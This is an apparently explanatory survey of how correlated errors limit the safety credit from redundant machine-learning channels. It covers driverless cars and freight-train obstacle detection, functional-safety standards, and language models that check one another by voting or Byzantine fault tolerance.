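Two channels whose errors have correlation ρ fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). In a safe system p is tiny and 1 − p is almost 1, so

p_system ≈ ρp + p²

The first term is larger than the second whenever ρ is larger than p. In the example above, p is about 0.000014, so even a correlation of 0.01 makes the first term about 700 times as large as the second, and the car exceeds its limit by the same factor. To bring the car back under the limit, each channel must fail no more than once in 50 million kilometres. This is 100 times the failure rate allowed for the whole system, so a correlation of 0.01 limits the saving to a factor of about 100. Testing both channels separately reduces the saving to a factor of about 40.

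| Channels | Correlation between failures | Test images, most favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several tested as a single system | Any | 1.5 trillion |
| Two | 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three | 0.01 | 5 billion |
| Two | 0 | 52 million |
| Three | 0 | 1.5 million |

Real networks have correlations far above 0.01. The traffic-sign networks that Wen and colleagues trained had a correlation of about 0.41. At that level, the saving would be a factor of 2.4, and testing the two channels separately would use it up. Gottschalk and colleagues expect a factor of ten at most, even at the lowest correlation in their own experiments.

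A developer who believes that two channels have a much lower correlation still has to prove it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about 2.7/p_limit trials, where p_limit is the failure rate allowed for the whole system. That is only about 10% fewer than the 3/p_limit trials needed to test the system directly.

The reason is that joint failures are equally rare whether the tester looks for them directly or among one channel's failures. The two channels each fail once in 50 million kilometres. To show that the second repeats fewer than 1% of the first one's failures, the tester needs, by the 3/p rule, about 300 failures of the first channel, none repeated by the second. Collecting them takes 15 billion kilometres, the same distance as the direct test.

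Testers could collect failures faster by choosing difficult images or generating them in a simulator, which Gottschalk and colleagues mention as active areas of research. But an overlap measured on hand-picked foggy images applies only to those images. To generalize from it, the tester would still have to know how often such fog occurs and what other difficult conditions the selection left out. Gottschalk and colleagues also choose not to skip images without other road users, because cars on autopilot have had fatal accidents in scenes that a person would have considered harmless.

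### A favourable calculation for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) reach a much more hopeful result in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They consider freight trains running at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open lines with no staff on board. The hazard is that the obstacle detector reports a clear track when something is on it. They calculate that this hazard is within an accepted limit, even if the detector uses only cameras.

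The proposed obstacle detector for trains starts with a module of two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network. The recommended choice for the other is conventional image processing without machine learning, though a second, differently trained network is also an option. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel detects one, and if the two estimate different distances, it reports the shorter one. Three such modules feed another voter, which makes the train brake at once unless all three agree. The design can treat every disagreement as a reason to brake because a train can stop safely almost anywhere.

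The limit is one dangerous miss per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This corresponds to safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3), the second highest of four levels for how dependable a safety function has to be. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that SIL 4 is unnecessary because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train does. They cite a German research project that also considered SIL 3 the strictest level needed, but the railway standards do not yet set a figure for driverless trains.

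The calculation itself is short. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles, which is within reach of published systems. If the two channels err independently, a module misses 0.04² = 0.16%. The train meets an obstacle, or gets badly degraded images, twice a day. One module therefore produces

(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour,

which is over a thousand times the limit. (Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not fit their formula but would also be far too high.) If the three modules are independent as well, the rate falls to

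(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times below the limit.

Nearly all of this safety comes from assuming that the channels fail independently, rather than from testing. At two obstacles a day, the limit allows the complete detector to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Proving that directly would take about 2.5 million varied encounters without a miss, while proving that one channel misses fewer than 4% of obstacles could take as few as 75.

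The next table shows what happens to the result if the channels overlap as much as the traffic-sign networks did:

| Assumption | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|
| All six channels independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit for SIL 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Correlation of 0.41 inside each module, modules independent | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Channels independent inside each module, but each further module repeats 44% of the earlier modules' misses | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

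The traffic-sign networks learned from the same images, so a network and a conventional image processor may well share fewer misses than those networks did. But even if the channels inside each module are independent, each further module can repeat no more than 2.7% of the misses that the earlier modules share. Equivalently, the detector uses up its whole allowance if one obstacle in about 830,000 is of a kind that no camera channel recognises.

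### Can anyone test the assumption?

Gleirscher and colleagues do not simply assume that the channels are independent. For the hardware, they rely on the separate cameras, boards and power supplies. For bad weather, they expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become useless, for example because fog makes successive images identical, and to stop the train. Both channels could still evaluate clear images in a similar way.

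One proposed statistical test checks whether two redundant channels base their answers on related sets of pixels. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. The tester then compares the two channels' sets over many images with a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two quantities are related. If the sets are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

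The test does not fit the claim well. When both channels correctly detect a fallen tree, the essential pixels of both should lie on the tree, so the sets will be related even if the channels' errors are not. Conversely, two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothing against a dark embankment. Finding no relation also does not prove there is none, particularly at the very low levels this design needs. Comparing the channels' errors directly would be more informative, but the 3/p rule would apply again. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from their test.

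They also propose a way to measure how often a single channel errs, based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every kind of coupon. With ten equally common kinds, it takes about 29 draws on average. Here the coupons are groups of obstacle images that the network treats alike. The tester draws random images until every known group has turned up, then calculates how many more draws would very probably turn up a further group that the network fails to recognise, if one exists.

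This method makes the test more systematic, but the 3/p rule still applies to a kind of obstacle that nobody has thought of. If one image in a million shows such an obstacle, the tester needs about three million random images for a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop this part of the work further. They find the groups by analysing a network's layers mathematically, and estimate the network's remaining error rate with an upper confidence limit. Such an estimate could support the 4% figure for one channel. The system-level calculation still relies on redundant, independent channels and leads to the same conclusion, that driverless freight trains are certifiable now. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now, because obstacle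 detectors are not reliable enough above 120 km/h.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Any of the six channels can stop the train, so if each raised one false alarm per 100 hours, independently of the others, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

### What the safety standards allow

Safety standards offer another way to earn credit. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for cars from ASIL A (the least strict) to ASIL D, with QM (ordinary quality management) below ASIL A. The grade determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component. Under ASIL decomposition, they may divide one requirement between two components and develop one or both to a lower grade. For example, they can replace one ASIL D component with two at ASIL B, or with one at ASIL D and one at QM.

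The procedure requires each component to satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, and the two components to be sufficiently independent. Engineers show independence by analysing how one cause could affect both. Two identical copies of a program are not sufficiently independent.

It would be difficult to develop two neural networks to ASIL B and show that they are sufficiently independent. ISO 26262 does not explain how to develop a network to ASIL B. If both networks learned from the same labelled images, an analysis of common causes would have to include every gap and wrong label in that dataset. The standard also sets no threshold for sufficient independence, such as a maximum error correlation, so the developer and the assessor would have to agree on what is enough.

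*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* considers another way to earn safety credit under ISO 26262. The standard generally treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because it is so unlikely. The paper suggests that wrong outputs from three or more redundant learned components might count as safe for the same reason, if the components work independently. For the traffic-sign networks, however, the usual formula gives a rate of about 1.2% for all three being wrong on the same sign, which is not negligible. The paper also concludes that decomposition is the only way to lower a component's grade after the hazard analysis, so each redundant network may still need the measures its original grade requires.

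IEC 61508 treats hardware failures and design mistakes separately. Engineers can generally claim a higher integrity level for a function that still works after one hardware fault than for one that does not. They then subtract the effect of common causes using the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also affect the other channels. The standard's scoring method gives points for measures such as separate cables and different technologies, and produces β values between 0.5% and 10%.

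The beta factor plays the same part in a hardware calculation as ρ does in the formula for networks. Both set a floor on how often the channels fail together, βp for hardware and ρp for networks, and halving p only halves this floor. But a pair of sensors with a β of 5% fails together far less often than a pair of networks with an overlap of 44%. The scoring method also does not cover training data or pretrained weights.

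IEC 61508 is stricter about design mistakes. Engineers can claim one level more for two sufficiently independent components together than for either alone, but they can do this only once. Two components suitable for SIL 2 can therefore serve a SIL 3 function, but adding a third and a fourth does not qualify them for SIL 4. The calculation for freight trains instead multiplies the error rates of six channels that could each miss one obstacle in 25.

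Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults. They therefore turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets a safety argument include errors that remain after training. UL 4600 sets no numerical limits for integrity levels, so they take their limit from elsewhere. They also use a rule in EN 50129 to argue that they need not detect triple faults, although they say the standard's redundancy provisions do not cover imperfect training.

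### Newer documents on AI

Standards bodies have begun to fill the gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, includes redundancy and diversity among the measures a designer can use, along with supervision by a conventional function. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements.

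ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a provisional specification for cars. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe it as a four-phase life cycle, from choosing an AI approach to testing the finished system, in which developers gather evidence for a safety argument. They note that it does not specify which safety requirements the AI has to meet. Developers who follow it will still have to argue for redundancy case by case.

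Zeller and Schnitzer, both at Siemens, tried to build such an argument for the obstacle detector of a driverless regional train. They listed ways in which AI can undermine safety, such as wrong labels or unrepresentative training data, and looked for evidence that each was under control. They found suitable methods for many of these problems but not for others, including unreliable behaviour in rare situations, the gap between synthetic and real images, and uncertainty in the network's outputs.

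Rare situations matter most for redundancy. To control them, Zeller and Schnitzer would need a way to identify them in advance and a reliable alarm for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A second network provides such an alarm only if it responds differently from the first, and the theory of varying difficulty gives a reason to expect that it often won't on the hardest inputs.

### SAFEXPLAIN's three roles for deep learning

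How much credit redundant networks need depends on what else stands between their errors and an accident. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU research project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center from 2022 to 2025, organised its safety architectures on this principle. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report in the EU's research database, the project distinguished three roles for machine learning. The train in this table is an illustration and not one of the project's case studies:

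| Role of the network | Example | If the network misses an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Provides complementary information | It highlights possible obstacles on the driver's screen | The driver and the conventional brakes work as before |
| Intervenes in safety management | It can trigger the brakes, and so can a conventional system | The conventional system may still stop the train |
| Implements the safety function | It alone decides whether the track is clear | Only another network can stop the train |

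A second network is a convenience in the first role, but the safety case depends on it in the third, so the developer must prove that the networks' errors overlap very little.

The project's main demonstrator, a simulation of one spacecraft docking with another, avoided that problem. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a setup in which AI influences decisions without determining them alone, which is closest to the middle role. A network identified the target satellite and estimated its position and orientation, while other components checked for faulty sensors and for inputs that drifted from what the network had learned. Because the components are replaceable, the same framework could also support assisted braking in cars or anomaly detection on trains.

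The project presented its final results in autumn 2025. At an event hosted by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, the Italian space company AIKO demonstrated the docking system on a small commercial computer. The system used the project's second safety pattern, which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. The presenters added sensor noise, delayed some images and altered the model, and the diagnostics detected every disturbance.

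This shows that the parts work together on realistic hardware. It provides little evidence about shared errors, because none of those disturbances involves an intact network misjudging a good image. AIKO also does not report the number of trials, the false alarm rate or an estimate of how often redundant networks were wrong together. An assessor would need all three before granting credit for redundancy.

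SAFEXPLAIN also produced *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex to conventional functional safety management that adds steps for AI to the usual sequence of specifying, building and testing. The project also developed checks on whether a prediction can be trusted. One looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained to recognise only people. This check can raise an alarm even when two networks confidently agree that nothing is there, an error that comparing their outputs would miss.

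### A second network or a conventional monitor?

The other channel can be a monitor instead of a second network. A monitor is a simpler component that follows written rules and overrides the network when the network's output looks dangerous. For example, a laser scanner with a few lines of logic could stop a vehicle whenever something large is within braking distance, regardless of the network's output.

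The case for the monitor begins with a simple fact about probabilities. Two channels can never fail together more often than the better of them fails alone:

P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

If a monitor meets the safety target by itself, the system meets it too, even if the network fails on exactly the same inputs, so nobody has to measure the correlation between their errors. This reasoning underlies splitting an ASIL D requirement into one component at ASIL D and one at QM. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, the network then no longer counts as safety-related, and the monitor takes on the network's original grade. Engineers still have to show that a crash or a power failure in the network cannot disable the monitor.

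If neither network meets the target alone, the same inequality guarantees nothing better than the lower of their two error rates. Any further safety credit requires evidence that their errors differ.

A monitor is also easier to certify. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) points out that engineers cannot apply source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing to a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, but can develop a separate safe track by conventional methods. The evidence for a monitor also lasts longer, because its rules stay the same when developers retrain the networks. Developers retrain often, and each retraining can change which inputs two networks both get wrong, so they would have to measure that overlap again.

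In the catalogue of design patterns that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki use, a simple checker covers implausible outputs and, if it runs on separate hardware, random faults. It also covers systematic faults, but only under the explicit assumption that a fault in the main component will not recur in the checker. That assumption is easier to argue for a checker that applies a page of braking rules than for a second network trained on similar images.

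All of this depends on finding a rule that is simpler than the task, which is sometimes possible. In the freight-train design, the conventional signalling system still controls which sections of track a train may enter, so no mistake by the obstacle detector can give the train permission to enter an occupied section. A monitor can likewise enforce a speed limit if it gets the limit from a reliable source.

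No one can write a short rule that distinguishes a sign reading 20 from one reading 70. Zeller and Schnitzer state that traditional automation alone is not sufficient to detect obstacles for a driverless train, so their project turned to machine learning. A laser scanner that triggers the brakes for every large object would also do so for a drifting plastic sheet, and it might not detect obstacles far enough ahead for a train that needs hundreds of metres to stop.

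The freight-train design shows how the advantage can disappear. Its second channel uses conventional software, which engineers can specify, review and test in the usual way, but the calculation assumes that this channel misses 4% of obstacles, the same as the network. Even software without bugs may fail to recognise a fallen branch in poor light. The second channel cannot meet the target by itself, so it earns credit only if its misses are independent of the network's. Using a different method is only weak evidence that they are. On Belgian traffic signs, a support vector machine repeated 93 of a network's 130 errors, although both had learned from the same images.

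A second network is therefore most useful for errors that the monitor cannot detect. It can contradict a plausible but wrong label in ordinary conditions, without stopping the vehicle for every unusual object. With the overlap measured for traffic signs, it would expose at least 56% of the first network's errors. That is a large gain for passengers, but it adds little to a safety calculation that needs a thousandfold improvement. The second network may expose more errors if it uses another kind of sensor.

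A designer can use both redundant networks and a monitor, and claim safety credit only for the monitor. Suppose a driverless shuttle on a factory site has two networks that recognise people, and its monitor is a certified laser scanner that stops it for anything within three metres. At walking pace, the scanner is enough to meet the safety target, and the networks make the ride smoother by slowing the shuttle earlier. At 50 km/h, the shuttle can no longer stop within three metres, so its safety depends on how often both networks miss the same person.

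## Do language models make independent enough errors to check one another?

Unlike a sign classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, a general-purpose language model writes out its answer and can attempt almost any text task. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes having one language model check another's output as a default tool for overseeing AI. As with a pair of sign classifiers, nobody notices a mistake that both models make.

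Comparing answers is harder because two models can give the same advice in different words. The models are also more alike than their number suggests, because many learned from much the same public text and a few companies supply most of the widely used ones. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and found little variety in meaning, even across 20 providers. They suspect that training data and methods have converged, and that some models may have learned from the outputs of others.

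Models are also more likely to all fail at once on open-ended questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model got each question right with the options, but without them all the models got the same 10 wrong. Guessing explains part of the difference, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and with dozens of models at least one will usually guess correctly. Most measurements of shared errors use multiple-choice questions, so they may understate how often all models fail together.

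### Asking the same model again

The easiest way to check a language model's answer is to ask the same model again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the second answer can differ from the first. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into variance, which changes from run to run, and bias, which repeats. Asking again can expose only errors due to variance.

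Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, then when the first answer is wrong, a second answer from the same model is also wrong about 84% of the time, and an answer from another model about 54% of the time. Combining answers from three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three answers from the best model.

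Choosing models from different makers may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Both models accepted 8.9% of the false claims in different-family pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs, but a second way of reading the verdicts reversed this small advantage. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer learns much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

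Two models can also be connected even though different companies made them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Chen's largest test used competition mathematics and included 67 models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

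| Study | Models and task | Shared errors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models, 14,042 questions with four options | Same wrong option on 60% of the questions both got wrong | 33% if they chose wrong options at random |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 models, 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | Same wrong option on 42% | 13% if they chose at random |
| Kohli | 9 models, 1,000 sentence pairs | All nine wrong on 5.1% | Under 0.1% if errors were independent |
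| Chen | 67 models, 330 mathematics problems | All 67 wrong on 5.2% | About 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs |

The random baseline in the first two rows favors the conclusion that models are alike, because some wrong options are plausible to everyone. The last row shows that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. The rate predicted from those correlations was less than half the true rate. Chen's figure is based on only 17 problems, but the gap remained in a second set of mathematics problems and in programming tasks.

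Unanimity among Kohli's nine models was weaker evidence than it looked. They all gave the same label for 319 sentence pairs, and about 29 of those labels were wrong. By the effective-number formula that Choi and colleagues used for medical images, the nine models counted as 2.2. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. (The right answer here is whatever most of 100 people chose, and the test included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors are matters of opinion.)

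Other groups of models scored lower by voting than their best member did alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In the image-question tests of *Hidden Clones*, five of the 17 models came from one family, and by making the same mistakes they helped outvote the best model when it was correct.

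Choosing carefully which models vote together helps a little. Tieman and Markou estimated how much structure two models' responses share by measuring how well a compression program could shrink them together. They then picked groups of five models whose responses shared little structure. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, while other groups of equal ability gave 12.7. The selected groups also gave slightly more right answers. The method needs no answer key, so a developer could use it before collecting any test data.

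A system can also catch some shared errors by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues, for example, pair the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, and the system can detect this without knowing which claim is true. This check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It misses the rest because a model that accepts only the false claim of a pair doesn't contradict itself.

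### Do better models share more of their errors?

On exam questions, more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In the 71-model leaderboard, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of their joint errors on which they gave the same wrong answer was about 14 percentage points higher. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. In the larger leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points, a shared company about 7 and a shared architecture about 8. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability increases, and its project page describes this trend across more than 100 models with public weights.

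As with the fine-tuned medical-image networks, better training may remove the errors that only one model makes and leave mainly the shared ones. But undetected errors can still become less frequent. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and share half of their errors, both are wrong on 15%. If two better models are each wrong on 10% and share 70% of their errors, both are wrong on only 7%. The second pair is safer, even though the checker catches a smaller fraction of the first model's errors.

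### Redundant programs written by AI

Programs are easier to compare than prose because a voter can run them and compare their outputs. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the original missile specification. The 48 that passed the 200-case entry test were then tested on a million random inputs.

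Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Within each of the three programming languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 of these inputs, so at least 399 must have been the same in all three languages.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a flat triangle, that circle is far too big. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

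Voting in groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures. Ron and colleagues report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, but 10,296 of those contained at least two programs that never failed on their own. Of the remaining 7,000 groups, where the vote depended on programs failing on different inputs, 1,548 had no failures.

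### Redundancy effectiveness

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more varied tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated majority votes among three or five of the rest.

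They define redundancy effectiveness as the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually achieves:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently. A program or a vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test.

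Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None passes all ten, so R_single is 0. If their failures were independent, at least two would pass any given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and the vote would pass all ten tests with probability 0.972¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. Now suppose that in 33 of 100 such groups, the three programs fail different tests, so the vote is fully correct and R_vote is 0.33. In the other 67, at least two programs fail the same test, so the vote fails it too. The effectiveness is 0.33/0.75 = 0.44.

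That is also about what Nogueira and colleagues measured:

| How the programs were chosen | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting with five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Using different models helped most, and asking the same model to be unconventional hardly helped. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, slightly below GPT-OSS alone, at 0.98. The independence baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so effectiveness would probably be below 1 even for programmers who worked in complete isolation.

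Programs that fail in different ways can also share an underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the same shortcut. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's values were arranged.

Stronger models' failures were less alike in this study, unlike on exam questions. The two results measure different things, because Kim and colleagues checked whether two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests. Weaker models also shared elementary mistakes that the strongest avoided. In one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow. Whether more capable models make more similar errors therefore seems to depend on the task, so a developer cannot assume either answer.

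### Filtering out rare calls before the vote

Withholding a code suggestion usually does a programmer little harm. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (Matsuda, Machida and Lo, 2026) studies models that read a description and the first lines of a Java method, then suggest which functions to call next from a library's application programming interface (API). A suggestion counts as correct only if the whole sequence of calls matches the original code. This makes answers easy to compare, but a different solution that works is marked wrong.

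The models are less reliable on rarely used calls, because they saw few examples in training. The system therefore filters twice:

1. A classifier rejects requests that will probably need rare calls, which removes 51.6% of them.
2. Three small language models each suggest a sequence for the remaining requests.
3. The system discards any suggestion that contains a rare call.
4. It reports a sequence only if a majority agrees on it.

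The published rates give these results per 1,000 requests:

| Arrangement | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 463 | 537 | 0 |
| Best single model, requests filtered | 253 | 231 | 516 |
| Three models voting, requests filtered | 264 | 55 | 681 |
| Three models voting, requests and suggestions filtered | 162 | 31 | 807 |

With both filters, 83.8% of the reported sequences are correct, compared with 46.3% for the best model alone. Most of the improvement comes from requiring agreement, which cuts wrong suggestions from 231 to 55 without reducing the number of correct ones. Also filtering the suggestions removes 102 correct ones and 24 wrong ones, which raises the share that are correct only from 82.7% to 83.8%. With five models, the same filter lowers that share from 83.1% to 60.8%.

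### Byzantine fault tolerance

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a stricter form of voting. Byzantine fault tolerance comes from distributed computing, where it keeps a group of computers in agreement even if some behave arbitrarily, for example by sending different answers to different members. To tolerate f faulty members, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members, and at least 2f + 1 must approve each decision. One faulty model therefore requires a group of four, three of which must agree.

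In the best-known version, one model acts as leader and proposes an answer. The others exchange messages to confirm that they all received the same proposal, and the system acts on it once enough of them commit. If the leader cannot get agreement, the group replaces it. The group cannot approve two conflicting answers because any two sets of three models out of four share at least two members. At most one of those is faulty, so at least one is sound and will not approve both answers.

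Checking free text requires a way to compare the models' outputs. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing each output to a label or a command, or having the other models judge the leader's answer. With the second option, several judges may accept the same false claim, which is the problem Gorbett and colleagues measured.

The guarantee holds only while no more than f members are faulty. It covers agreement rather than correctness, so a model that follows the protocol but gives a wrong answer must count as faulty. Suppose four models are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong on 1.4% of questions. If any two models shared half their errors, that pair alone would both be wrong on 2.5%. When two models are wrong, the two correct ones cannot reach the required three votes by themselves, and if three models give the same wrong answer, the protocol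 accepts it.

On difficult questions, more models can routinely be wrong than the group can tolerate. A group of nine can tolerate two faulty members, but in Kohli's main test an average of 2.9 of the nine were wrong on each item.

deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that one flaw affecting more than f members voids the guarantee. Their own driving example shows what is at stake. Four of five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on because the fifth is outvoted. They present this as the system correcting a mistake, but the votes would look the same if the four had made it.

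They propose building the members differently and cite the Space Shuttle as an example. Four of its computers ran the same software and voted, while a fifth carried an independently written backup program. For AI, they suggest adding a simpler rule-based system for cases that all the neural networks might misjudge. They report no experiment showing how much this would reduce shared errors. Tolerating even one faulty model also takes about four times the computing of running a single model.
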